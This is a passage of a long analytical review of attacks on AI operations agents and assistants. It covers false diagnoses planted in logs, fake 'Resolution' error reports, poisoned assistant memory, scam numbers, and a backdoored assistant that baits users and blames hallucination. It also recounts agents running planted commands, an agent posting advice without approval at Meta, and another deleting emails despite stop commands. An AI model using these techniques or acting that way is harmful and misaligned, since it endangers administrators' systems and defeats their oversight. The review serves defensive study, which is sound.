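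The text is a pretext even though it recommends a repair, just as the caller with the broken phone used a pretext to ask for something. It works if the model believes the attacker's story, even if the model would not accept the attacker's authority to give orders. If the server really were too old, upgrading it would be sensible. An agent can therefore refuse every order it finds in a log and still fall for the diagnosis, unless it notices that the claim is false or that a stranger wrote it.

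Pasquini and colleagues tested the difference by replacing the false diagnosis with ten ordinary prompt injections, each written to elicit the same kind of harmful repair. They tried each injection three times on the combination of application, model and agent that had been easiest to attack, and none succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures in 53.6% of the runs, and ignored the text in 42.9%.

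The comparison is somewhat biased against orders. The ten injections came from public sources, and several were tricks for getting a chatbot to drop its safety rules, such as pretending that the request is for a novel. Such tricks would look strange in a server log whatever the request. The test shows that a story written for the situation works far better than stock phrases, but a more carefully written order might have done better than these ten.

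Pandey and Bhujang found a similar pattern when the attacker wanted the assistant to recommend doing nothing. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read artificial security logs with 120 attacks in each test. Orders to ignore previous instructions never got it to classify an attack as harmless. With no defences in place, a fake note from the security team approving the entry worked 68% of the time.

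Summaries were easier to corrupt. When the planted text imitated the end of the log followed by a verdict of "benign", 96% of the undefended summaries omitted the attack, played it down or described it as needing no action. Almost none explicitly labelled the attack harmless, and an administrator whose summary omits the attack has no false statement to check.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple attempts to override a model's instructions.

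### The 180 trials

Pasquini and colleagues attacked three demonstration applications: a social network, an online astronomy shop and a hotel booking system. They tested two agent designs on each application. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, while Flash also supervises its own workflow and can take past failures into account. They ran both designs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents had up to 35 steps to read telemetry, run commands and submit a solution.

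The attacker wanted the agent to propose one of three repairs: adding a malicious software source, restoring a software version with known flaws, or weakening a setting, for example by moving the system's health checks from an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one. This made 36 combinations, and the researchers ran each five times on a freshly installed system. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's proposed repair matched the one the attacker wanted.

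About 90% of the attacks succeeded.

| Part of the set-up | Variant | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| | Astronomy shop | 92% |
| | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Older software version | 93% |
| | Malicious software source | 88% |
| | Weakened setting | 88% |

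The choice of agent design made almost no difference. Attacks succeeded less often against the newer model, GPT-4.1, and Pasquini and colleagues suggest that it more often detected the broken-looking log entries and the out-of-place advice in them. Still, 82% of the attacks succeeded against Flash running on GPT-4.1.

Downgrades may have worked best because they look most like a normal repair. But they beat the other two repairs by only about three trials out of 60, so the difference could be chance.

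The differences between applications depended mostly on what they log. The hotel system recorded only the web addresses that visitors requested, which garbled the planted text because spaces and punctuation in addresses are replaced with codes. At the astronomy shop, only 5.5% of the attacker's requests left the text anywhere in the telemetry, but that was usually enough because the agent only has to read the text once.

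The researchers analysed 20 failed runs and found that the agent had recognised an attack in only four. In the other 16, the text never reached the agent, or the agent read it and gave it little or no weight. An attacker can also try again after a failure.

The attack also works without an alarm. The researchers repeated it against agents that inspected the system on a schedule, using Flash with GPT-4.1, the most resistant combination. It succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

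### True details in a false story

The text planted in the social network said only that the web server was too old. The agent looked up the exact version running on the system and included it in its diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues report that agents often did this, though they don't say how often. They argue that such details, which outsiders cannot easily obtain, make the false diagnosis more credible to a human reviewer or another model checking the repair.

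In the help-desk calls, the criminals had to find the employee's ID number and social security digits before they could sound like insiders. An attacker who writes to a log can leave the search for insider details to the agent, which has legitimate access to them and looks for them as part of its job.

Suppose the web shop's assistant reports that version 4.2 of the payment module cannot connect to the database, and recommends going back to version 3.9. A careful engineer checks which version is running and finds 4.2, as the assistant said. The engineer now trusts the diagnosis more, but the check confirmed only the version number, which the assistant had looked up, and not the attacker's claim that this version causes the outage.

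The agent's report also leaves out the clearest sign of the deception. In the log, the explanation appears where a username should be, in an error about a user who does not exist.

### What the trials leave open

The trials measured what agents propose, and no human reviewed the proposals. The study therefore does not show that the added details persuade administrators, although it is reasonable to expect that they do. Separate evidence addresses whether people accept misleading proposals.

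Pasquini and colleagues used another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to judge whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's. They checked 20 of the runs by hand and found no mistakes, so a high error rate is unlikely, but 20 runs are too few to rule out an error rate of a few percent.

The applications had no real fault, so there was no true cause for the agent to find instead of the attacker's false one. During a real outage, the agent might find the actual cause first, but the attacker might also benefit because engineers would be in a hurry and the logs would already be full of errors. The study tested neither possibility. It also assumed that defenders did not know about the attack, except in separate tests of injection detectors and of the researchers' own defence, AIOpsShield, which replaces visitors' text before the agent reads it.

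The two models date from August 2024 and April 2025. Companies have since released several generations of models, so the 90% figure does not describe current agents.

### Later tests on newer models

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models in April 2026 on false repairs planted in cloud logs, error reports and similar records. Each model acted as a debugging assistant that could investigate and fix problems. It saw each of 32 planted texts five times, and the test software intercepted its commands to prevent damage. Shah also gave the models ten harmless records to measure how often they ran dangerous commands without an attacker.

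| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Ran any dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
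| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

GPT-4o appears in both studies and did much better here, but the figures are not comparable. Shah counted only commands the model ran exactly as the attacker wrote them, whereas Pasquini and colleagues counted any proposal that amounted to the attacker's repair.

The two Claude models were the most resistant, and Sonnet never ran a planted command. Sonnet recognised an injection in 72% of the trials, but in 19% it ran some other dangerous command of its own, which it never did on the harmless records. The planted text apparently still influenced its investigation. Opus ran dangerous commands about as often without an attacker as with one, so its figure is less informative about the attack.

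Disguising the command again worked better than openly trying to override the assistant. GPT-4o rejected a text that announced itself as a system override in all five trials, but in all five trials of another text, it followed a harmful command presented as the company's standard procedure, with a made-up procedure number. Devstral's justification for one such command was "The resolution is documented in the logs." The procedure number serves the same purpose as the corporate ID in the help-desk calls, except that nobody checked whether the procedure number existed.

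*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies planted text that gives a false origin. A record, such as an email, uses punctuation to separate the sender's name from the message. An attacker can imitate that punctuation inside the message, so that a model reads part of it as a second email from someone the user trusts. Ordinary software accepts only exact imitations, but models also accept approximate ones. The agent then continues the user's task using false information.

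Against agents with state-of-the-art defences, planted orders succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while this kind of false data succeeded in up to 50%. Choi and colleagues also used the method on commercial coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one attack, the agent ran malicious commands because a stranger's comment appeared to come from a maintainer of the software project. Defences that only look for orders would not catch such attacks, because the text can consist entirely of false statements.

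In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported a related attack that the security company Tenet discovered and calls "agentjacking". It uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. The details needed to submit a report are often public, so an attacker can send in a fake error with a section headed "Resolution" that contains a command. To a coding agent, this section looks the same as Sentry's own guidance. When a developer asks the agent to fix the open errors, the agent runs the attacker's command with the developer's privileges. SC Media reports that in Tenet's demonstration an agent downloaded and ran a malicious software package.

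According to Tenet, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, an agent cannot verify whether an error report came from a real crash, though a developer could. In this attack the developer had no chance to check, because the agent acted without proposing anything first.

Agents that only advise are harder to assess. Shah repeated the tests but told the models to investigate and report without making repairs. Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials, while the other seven models did so in fewer than 2%. Shah counted the commands the models ran but did not examine whether their reports recommended the planted repairs.

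## Reverse social engineering: when the administrator asks for the help

In reverse social engineering, the attacker leads the victim to ask for help and then provides it. Because the victim starts the conversation, the attacker doesn't need a reason for making contact, as a criminal who phones a help desk would. Social engineers sought this advantage long before language models existed. An attacker who influences an AI assistant's answer gains the same advantage when an engineer asks the assistant about an outage.

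### Sabotage, advertising and assistance

In *Social Engineering Fundamentals, Part I*, Granger (2001) divides the method into three steps and credits them to a paper by Rick Nelson. The attacker first sabotages something on the victim's network, then advertises by letting the victim know about someone who can fix the fault. When the victim calls, the attacker fixes it and asks for passwords or other information along the way.

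The fault can be imaginary. Whitaker's *Top 10 Social Engineering Tactics* gives the example of an email with a forged sender that tells staff their computers have a virus. The advertising can be simple. Allen's *The Use of 'Social Engineering' as a means of Violating Computer Systems* (2001) suggests that an attacker could leave business cards around the office, or put a phone number in the error message itself, so that the victim sees it when they need help.

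At the web shop, an attacker might disable an engineer's workstation and leave a card for "IT support" on the desk. The engineer calls and gets a working computer back. Granger points out that the victims never learn they dealt with an attacker, because their problem is fixed.

The drawback for the attacker is the preparation, which Granger describes as considerable. To target just one organisation, the attacker needs enough access to break something, a believable identity and the skill to repair the damage.

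### Why a victim who makes first contact is less suspicious

In *Reverse Social Engineering Attacks in Online Social Networks* (2011), Irani, Balduzzi and colleagues compare two ways of getting a password by phone. An attacker who calls employees and asks for it may make some of them suspicious. The attacker can instead forge an email from the system administrator a couple of days earlier, giving a number to call in case of problems. Employees who call that number will probably share more because they made the first contact.

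One reason is that people have learned to distrust unsolicited messages, and many filters look for them. When the victim makes the call, there is no unsolicited message to notice. The victim also chooses the time and the subject, so the conversation fits what they are already doing. A helper also has an obvious reason to ask questions and give instructions. Allen adds that the victim tends to see the helper as the more senior of the two.

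These explanations are plausible, but they come mostly from practitioners who did not measure them. Irani and colleagues measured how many people make contact, not how suspicious those people are afterwards.

### The profile that 17,000 people contacted

Irani and colleagues discovered part of their result by accident. For an earlier study, they had used a single Facebook account to look up more than 500,000 email addresses. Facebook treated each lookup as a sign that two people might know each other, and recommended the account to the people the researchers had looked up. Over nine months, more than 17,000 of those people, about 3.3%, contacted the account, although the researchers had not sent any of them a message.

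The account received 45 friend requests a day in the first two months and 75 a day in the next six, after it had begun to accept them. Accepting requests made the account look popular and led Facebook to recommend it to its new friends' friends.

The researchers then ran a controlled test with five invented profiles, each of which looked up 50,000 addresses. In a month, the most successful profile attracted friend requests from 0.35% of the people it looked up, and the least successful from 0.05%. The two most successful profiles showed attractive women, and the least successful used a cartoon instead of a photograph. About 10% of the messages mentioned Facebook's recommendation.

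Irani and colleagues also tested Friendster, a social network that showed users who had visited their profile. Their invented profiles visited 42,000 users. Between 0.25% and 1.2% a month visited back, much as on the other networks, but very few then sent a request or a message. The researchers conclude that an attractive profile is not enough and that victims also need a pretext for making contact, which Facebook's recommendation supplied. This is reasonable, but the two networks also had different users and customs, so the test does not isolate the effect of the recommendation. Accepting a stranger as a Facebook friend is also a much smaller step than changing a company's security settings.

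The Friendster attack was direct, because the targets could see the bait themselves. The Facebook attack was mediated. Its bait was an email lookup that no user saw, which Facebook turned into a suggestion of someone the user might know.

### The three steps with an assistant

An administrator who works with an assistant already has two of the things that the classic attacker had to create.

| Step | Attacker who deals with the victim | Attacker who works through an assistant |
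|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Breaks a computer or makes it look broken | Waits for one of the faults that administrators deal with every week |
| Advertising | Leaves a business card or a phone number | Leaves text where the assistant will find it, since the administrator already knows the assistant |
| Assistance | Takes the call, solves the problem and asks for a password | Does nothing more, because the assistant gives the advice |

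The attacker can still cause a fault, as Pasquini and colleagues did by flooding a website with faulty requests, but doesn't have to. The attacker also doesn't need to know how to repair anything, because the assistant can combine its own sound advice with the attacker's link or setting. If the repair works, the administrator is as satisfied as Granger's victims were.

The attacker gives up some control in exchange. An attacker posing as a helper on the phone can change the story when a caller hesitates, but one who planted a web page beforehand can't, and may not know which companies' assistants have retrieved the page or whether any of them relied on it.

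Suppose the web shop's engineer asks the assistant where to get a missing component, and the assistant has read a page that an attacker wrote. The engineer never sees that page, only a recommendation, in the assistant's usual style, to use the attacker's download site. This is a mediated attack in Irani and colleagues' sense, like the one in which Facebook's users saw a suggested friend but not the email lookup behind the suggestion.

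The word "reverse" fits less exactly. In the classic attack, the victim ends up talking to the attacker. This also happens when an administrator calls a false support number supplied by an assistant, but one who changes a setting on the assistant's advice may never contact the attacker. In both cases the administrator still asked for help, which is also what made the classic victims less suspicious.

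### Assistants that speak first

Some assistants give advice that nobody requested, such as the AWS agent that posted a diagnosis to Slack within five minutes of an alarm. If an attacker had planted the cause it reported, the attack would still be mediated, since Facebook's users had not asked for their recommendation either. But the colleague who reads the post in the morning did not start the conversation, so their lower suspicion needs a different explanation. They may trust the post because their company installed the agent, or because other people have already replied to it.

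In another case, the attacker asks the question. The social network X does not allow links in paid posts. WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, describes how criminals got around this by putting a malicious link in the small "from" field under a video. They then asked Grok, X's built-in chatbot, where the video came from. Grok read the field and repeated the link in a public reply from its trusted account. Researchers found hundreds of accounts doing this, and the paid posts often reached millions of views.

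The people who read Grok's reply had not asked for anything, so this attack is mediated but not reverse. The same could happen in a company's ticket system. A stranger opens a ticket with a link and a question for the assistant, and an administrator later reads the answer as the assistant's own contribution.

The term "reverse social engineering" fits worst when an attacker has altered the assistant to make the first suggestion. Wang, Feng and colleagues built such an assistant in *The Invitation Trap* (2026). It answers the user's question correctly, then offers a related next step, such as improving a script with a particular technique. If the user accepts, the next answer is harmful, for example a script that deletes files. If the user mentions the technique without accepting the offer, the assistant keeps trying to persuade them. If the user changes the subject, it behaves normally. If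 the user complains, it apologizes for a hallucination and promises that it will not happen again.

Wang and colleagues put the attack's overall success rate at up to 73.1%. They multiplied the probability that the user accepts the suggestion by the probability that the harmful answer then appears. The users in their tests were language models playing people with different levels of agreeableness, curiosity and expertise, from a trusting novice to a sceptical expert. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a real administrator would accept.

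The method's name, "proactive reverse social engineering", is almost a contradiction, because the user starts the conversation but the model chooses the subject that leads to the harm. The attack is also direct, because the user can see the bait, the model's suggestion, and no independent intermediary has picked it up from anywhere. The term "mediated attack" therefore fits an assistant that has read planted text, but fits poorly when the attacker has altered the assistant to do the baiting.

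### Bait on web pages

The closest match to the classic attack is a false support number, because the victim calls the attacker and asks for help. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape reported that scammers were getting assistants to give out their phone numbers as airlines' reservation and support lines. The scammers had put the numbers on hacked government and university websites, on popular blogs, and in YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. They made sure that the pages the model was likely to find were consistent with each other, without giving the model any instructions.

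The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records the same problem in the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Victims reported financial losses and unauthorised charges after calling the numbers. Gizmodo notes that con artists used the same method on ordinary Google Search for years. A search engine returned several pages that the user could compare, but an assistant may give one number and call it official.

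Sometimes an assistant supports a scammer who has not tried to manipulate it. Willison (2024) discusses a man who found a supposed Facebook support number and asked Meta's chatbot whether it was genuine. The chatbot wrongly confirmed that it was. The number belonged to a scammer, who wanted callers to download an app so that he could "help" them. Willison attributes the answer to hallucination, so the chatbot made up the endorsement rather than repeating the scammer's claim. An administrator who asks an assistant to check a vendor's number could get the same false reassurance.

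Attackers can also register web addresses that a language model has already made up, so that people who follow the model's answer reach the attacker's site. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this "phantom squatting". Because the address is new, it is on no blocklist and has no bad reputation for a filter to detect.

A case from February 2026 is closer to an administrator's work. Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!* describes a user who wanted to install OpenClaw, the AI agent mentioned earlier, on Windows. The user searched for it on Bing, whose AI suggested an attacker's GitHub page. The installer on that page put several programs on the computer that steal passwords and other data, and one that let criminals route their own traffic through the machine. A criminal who logs in with a stolen password through the victim's computer appears to be the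 victim, which can defeat fraud checks.

The attacker needed few tricks. The page was named "openclaw-installer" and displayed genuine code, mostly copied from a project by the internet company Cloudflare. The malware was in a separate download unrelated to that code. Huntress, a security company, concludes that hosting the malware on GitHub was enough to get Bing's AI to recommend it. An experienced person could have noticed that the instructions for Mac users fetched a program from a second, unrelated account. GitHub removed the pages within eight hours of Huntress's report, but someone put up an imitation a day later.

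This is a mediated attack that ended in an untrusted software source, one of the five kinds of weakened defence. Huntress does not report that the user was an administrator, but warns that a company's most technical users often have administrator privileges and are the ones who try out new tools.

### Shared conversations

On 5 December 2025, Huntress investigated an infected Mac and found no phishing email or malicious installer. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* explains that the owner had searched Google for a way to free up disk space. Two conversations that users had published as web pages on the chatbots' real websites, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok, appeared near the top of the results. The owner opened the ChatGPT conversation, read its step-by-step instructions and ran the command it recommended.

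An attacker had created the conversation. The command fetched a program that asked for the owner's password, used it to take full control of the computer, and then searched for saved logins and cryptocurrency wallets. The program restarted itself whenever the owner stopped it or rebooted the computer. Huntress found similar poisoned results for several other phrasings of the same question.

Huntress attributes the high ranking to manipulation of search results. The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025), an independent reproduction, found the ChatGPT conversation at the top of Google's sponsored results. The attacker therefore probably paid for at least some of the visibility, which would make it literally advertising, the second step of classic reverse social engineering.

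The owner never asked ChatGPT anything, so this was not a case of an assistant misleading its user. A search engine led them to a published conversation that an attacker had prepared, and ChatGPT's appearance and address made it look trustworthy. An administrator who reads such a page gets whatever a stranger wanted to publish, whereas an assistant answering their own question would at least take account of their situation.

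### Documents, emails and tickets

Attackers can aim bait at one company or person by putting it in a document or an email, whereas bait on a public web page reaches anyone who asks the right question. Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* (2026) reports an experiment in which the security company's researchers hid instructions in a shared document and an email, then had Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT read them.

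In one test, the user asked the assistant to find the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. The assistant followed the hidden instructions and answered with a web page that imitated an Amazon checkout. The page had fields for a password, an address and credit card details, and it sent whatever the user entered to the researchers' server. The attacker had decided in advance which details to collect, but the assistant designed the page to suit the request, so it could have imitated a bank's page if the question had been about banking.

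In a second test, the assistant collected personal details, such as the user's home address and daily routine, from its memory and connected services and put them in a file. Opening the file sent the details to the researchers, so the user did not have to type anything.

The first method could be adapted to target an administrator. An engineer who asks about a fault in the company's cloud account could receive a fake login page for that cloud, just when logging in is the natural next step. A ticket would be a good place for the bait, because many companies let customers open tickets and want their assistants to read them. Radware did not test tickets or administrators, and does not report how many people the pages would deceive. When its researchers later repeated the attacks, neither still worked on either assistant.

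### The assistant's memory

Many assistants store facts about their users between conversations, such as preferred formats and current projects. An attacker who gets one false entry into this memory can influence answers for as long as the entry remains.

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were doing this for advertising, and named the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button, which links to an assistant with a request already written in the input box. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the instruction arrives as if the user had typed it, a model that has learned to obey its user and distrust web pages has no obvious reason to reject it.

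Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses, not criminals. One was a security vendor that used its prompt to ask assistants to remember it as an authority for research on security topics. Some companies tried to get whole passages of marketing copy stored in the assistants' memory. Microsoft traced the trend to free, ready-made tools, which their makers promote as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

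These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many entries reached an assistant's memory or changed anyone's decision. It found that results varied between assistants and over time, and it says several previously reported attacks no longer work on its own assistant, Copilot. The figures come only from links in email, so they probably miss most of the buttons on websites.

None of these companies was trying to weaken anyone's security. But an attacker could use the same button to make an assistant remember a malicious download site as the best source of software updates. Weeks later, an administrator who has forgotten the button asks the assistant where to get an update, and it recommends the site. Microsoft illustrates this delay with a hypothetical finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on the advice of a poisoned assistant.

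Even honest advertising can make a later attack easier. Microsoft warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a website may also trust the comments strangers leave there. If a company's advertising leads an assistant to treat its site as an authority, an attacker can exploit that trust by posting a comment on the site.

According to Microsoft, attackers can also plant instructions in an assistant's memory by hiding them in documents, emails or web pages that the assistant reads, or by persuading users to paste in a prompt that contains them. Most assistants let users inspect and delete stored entries, but an administrator has to suspect the memory before checking it.

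### Whether deception through an agent is new

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that "agent-mediated deception" is a new kind of attack, fundamentally different from phishing, for two reasons. First, people are suspicious of an unexpected email, but they have chosen to delegate work to an agent, so they check whether the work is done instead of whether it is safe. Second, a phisher deceives the victim directly, whereas here the attacker corrupts what the agent reads, remembers or uses, and the agent then deceives the user. In the paper's experiment with 303 participants, only 8.6% noticed such an attack.

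Both differences from phishing are real, but neither is new. In 2001, Granger and Allen described victims who start the conversation, and ten years later Irani and colleagues described two-stage attacks that go through an intermediary. Li and colleagues compare their attack with phishing and misinformation, not with reverse social engineering, but the features they identify are largely those that separate reverse social engineering from ordinary social engineering. Their category is also wider than reverse social engineering, because it includes an email agent that secretly sends out private data and deletes the evidence. Such an agent is a confused deputy, since the attacker does not have to persuade the user of anything.

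OpenAI's response to Radware also favoured the older categories. According to the company that handled the report, OpenAI said Radware had not shown how its attack differed from others in which someone persuades a victim to open a malicious file. Radware replied that the victim starts the exchange, is waiting for the answer and receives the link from a system they already trust. It added that the assistant can tailor the deception to the victim's current task.

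Radware's first points describe reverse social engineering in a form Granger would have recognised, but the last describes a real change. Facebook could only pass on a name, a photograph and the suggestion that two people might know each other. An assistant can fit the attacker's story to the particular fault, as Pasquini and colleagues' agents did when they added true details to a false diagnosis. The assistant also completes the third step of the classic attack, so the attacker does not have to wait for the administrator to call.

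It is therefore more accurate to call this an old attack with a much better intermediary. The main improvement is that the attacker has less work to do. Granger considered reverse social engineering an advanced method because it took so much work to target a single organisation. Whoever uploaded the false OpenClaw installer needed some malware and a GitHub account, and did not have to choose a victim.

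## Wrong advice without an attacker

An assistant can lead an administrator to weaken a defence even if no attacker has tampered with the assistant or planted anything for it to read. This happened at Meta in March 2026.

### The incident at Meta

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal discussion forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer in the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which first reported the story after seeing internal messages and an incident report. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) adds that the agent should have shown the answer only to the engineer.

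The answer was wrong, and an employee acted on it. For almost two hours, Meta staff could reach sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta classed the incident as "SEV1", its second-highest severity rating. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, Meta also had no evidence that anyone exploited the access or made data public.

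The employee's change widened access for colleagues but not for strangers. Neither The Verge nor The Decoder describes the original question or the setting the employee changed, so it is hard to judge how easily a careful reader could have spotted the mistake.

Other accounts differ in the details. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts the exposure at over two hours and implies that the person who asked the question also followed the answer. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, describes a routine query to the agent itself rather than a colleague's forum question. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) dates the incident to 18 March, although press reports place it in the week before.

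The accounts also leave some doubt about who knew the answer came from an AI. The Decoder reports that the post carried a label, which ITPro does not mention. Clayton told The Verge that "the employee interacting with the system" knew it was a bot, citing a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. The quoted phrase could mean the engineer who ran the agent or the employee who followed its advice. The footer shows only that the information was there to read. The employee's reply would be better evidence, but Clayton did not quote it.

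### Whether a human could have made the same mistake

Clayton's defence was that the agent took no technical action. It only posted inaccurate advice, which a human could also have done, and the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on it had "known better, or did other checks".

*Multiview*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, cites a technical forum question about a web server that was refusing a legitimate user. The answer with the most votes recommended switching off the server's access control completely. A Meta engineer could have given a colleague equally harmful advice without needing special permissions.

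Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". The Decoder mentions two other incidents alongside this one. An OpenClaw agent deleted the emails of Summer Yue, the head of safety at Meta's AI division, and ignored her commands to stop, and code changes by agents contributed to a 13-hour outage of an AWS tool. Tighter permissions could have prevented both incidents, but would not have prevented a wrong answer in a forum.

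However, Clayton's comparison leaves out that the engineer never approved the agent's answer. A person who answers a question has at least read their own answer and, as The Verge points out, might also have tested further before sharing it. The agent changed no settings, but it posted directly, so the engineer had no chance to correct or withhold the answer. The Verge also notes that nobody knows whether the engineer meant to post the answer anyway, so a review might have made little difference.

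People ask questions in forums because they do not know the answer, so it is also unreasonable to expect the employee to have known better. A label can warn them that an AI wrote the advice, but they still have to find out whether it is correct.

Finally, the fact that a human could have made the same mistake does not show that humans make it as often as agents do. Even if an agent's error rate is no higher than a colleague's, it can answer far more questions, so the company's forum may contain more wrong answers.

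### Why mistakes may lean towards weaker security

The mistake at Meta might just as well have locked employees out of data they needed. There is an argument, though, that mistakes in running computer systems tend to weaken security more often than they strengthen it:

1. Many faults occur because a protection is doing its job.
2. Removing the protection clears the fault at once.
3. The person who had the problem reports success.
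4. The cost appears later or never.

If all four statements are true, a harmful repair looks good to everyone involved, and whoever recommended it has no reason to recommend something else next time.

Protections cause many faults. Shen and colleagues describe "access-deny issues", in which a system wrongly refuses a legitimate user, as a common problem for administrators. The blocked database in Samaddar's test of Azure SRE Agent was a similar case. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2025) analysed 316 questions about hardening (making a system more difficult to attack) on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It found that wrong settings were a significant challenge, particularly in access control, and that administrators often ran into trouble while trying to follow established hardening measures. But outages also come from full disks, broken machines and bugs in new software.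 The argument does not apply to mistakes about those faults, because they usually don't involve a protection that could be removed.

The claim that removing a protection clears the fault is the strongest part of the argument. Shen and colleagues give the example of a web server that cannot deliver a page because it lacks permission to enter one of the folders above it. A careful administrator must find out which folder is responsible and which permission is missing, then grant the server that permission on that folder. People on forums commonly suggest opening all the folders to everyone, which works even if the administrator knows neither. Because a broad repair like this can succeed without an exact diagnosis, an assistant that is unsure of the cause has a better chance of ending the outage by recommending it than by recommending a narrow one.

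Shen and colleagues' diagnostic tool, also called Multiview, takes advantage of this. On a copy of the system, it removes all access checks from one component and repeats the refused request. If the system still refuses, the cause lies in another component. An administrator who runs the same test on the live system may be tempted to leave the checks off once the request succeeds. If a second protection also blocks the request, the administrator may remove that too and forget to restore the first.

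User feedback is also one-sided. According to Shen and colleagues, users tell administrators when a system denies them access, but rarely notice or complain when they have too much.

Administrators also make systems too strict, and every access-deny issue is a case in which the rules block a legitimate user. But that user complains until someone changes the rule, while a rule that is too loose stays in place. This difference explains part of the lean towards weaker security, which would exist even if administrators and their assistants made both kinds of mistake equally often.

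The harm from wrong advice comes after a delay, but the length of the delay varies. Shen and colleagues write that organisations discovered excessive permissions only after attackers had used them. But at Meta the exposure ended within hours, so a company that monitors access to its data can notice such a mistake before it does much harm.

### Mistakes in the other direction

Assistants can also be too cautious. In a study by Banstola and colleagues, analysts corrected their assistant only towards less caution. If the analysts were right, all the mistakes they corrected were cases of excessive caution.

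In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found the same tendency in some models they asked to audit code. They took pairs of functions, which are short sections of a program, from real software. One function in each pair had a security flaw, and the other was the same function after developers fixed it. A perfect auditor would have called half the functions vulnerable. DeepSeek Flash, running with step-by-step reasoning, called 69% of them vulnerable and cleared only 36% of the fixed versions. The larger DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 79% in a smaller sample.

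In both studies, people asked the assistant to look for danger. During an outage, the engineer asks it to restore a service, and a repair counts as successful if the service comes back. The direction of an assistant's mistakes may therefore depend more on the request than on the model. One could test this by giving the same assistant two tasks on the same system, fixing an outage and reviewing security.

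Excessive caution also causes problems, such as lost orders or so many false alarms that analysts stop reading them. These problems are easier to notice than an open database, so they are more likely to lead to a correction.

### Fixes copied from forums and manuals

Administrators were choosing insecure repairs before they had AI assistants. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that administrators often grant too much access through trial and error. Shen and colleagues report that 38.1% of the cases in that research ended with an insecure setting.

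Shen and colleagues also gave five real access-deny issues to 20 people (11 professionals and nine graduate students). Without help, 44.0% of their repairs were insecure. With Multiview, which lists several possible repairs and shows who would gain access through each, only 2.0% were insecure, and participants took 62.0% less time on average. The study was small and the tool's developers ran it, but the difference suggests that participants mostly chose insecure repairs because they could not see the alternatives or the consequences. An assistant that offers one broad repair also leaves an administrator without that information.

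Automated advice had this weakness too. Shen and colleagues describe older tools that recommended repairs based on how people had solved similar problems. For one access-deny issue, such a tool proposed giving every user of the system full privileges.

Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations*, asked administrators about their own mistakes. They interviewed six people in an online chat, then surveyed 221 current and former operators in the summer of 2017. Of these, 76.9% acknowledged making a mistake in a system's settings that affected security. The share rose to 88.7% after they saw a list of examples. The most common mistakes were late or missing updates, faulty scripts, and wrong settings on firewalls, which filter network traffic.

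Only 30.8% of the operators knew that one of their mistakes had led to a security incident. The average operator had made more than four of the 12 kinds of mistake on the list, so most mistakes apparently had no consequences that anyone noticed. This supports the claim that the consequences come late or never. The number of insecure systems is also hard to estimate, because the interviewees typically discovered mistakes through an incident, an audit or luck.

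One interviewee described online tutorials whose instructions let everyone read, change and run every file in a folder. He said an experienced administrator would never do this, "but it's written on the Internet". Another explained that getting a new system to work usually matters more than learning which settings make it secure. A third had exposed countless internal systems of a hospital by misconfiguring a firewall when he had recently left school and had very little training.

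But copying is only part of the explanation. Of the seven personal causes of such mistakes that the survey asked about, lack of knowledge ranked first, at 78.7%, and the use of poor sources ranked last. The survey also covered causes in the working environment, and 76.9% of operators had seen mistakes that arose because one person had sole responsibility, as the engineer at the web shop does at night. The operators were volunteers, mainly from Europe, so the percentages may not apply to administrators in general.

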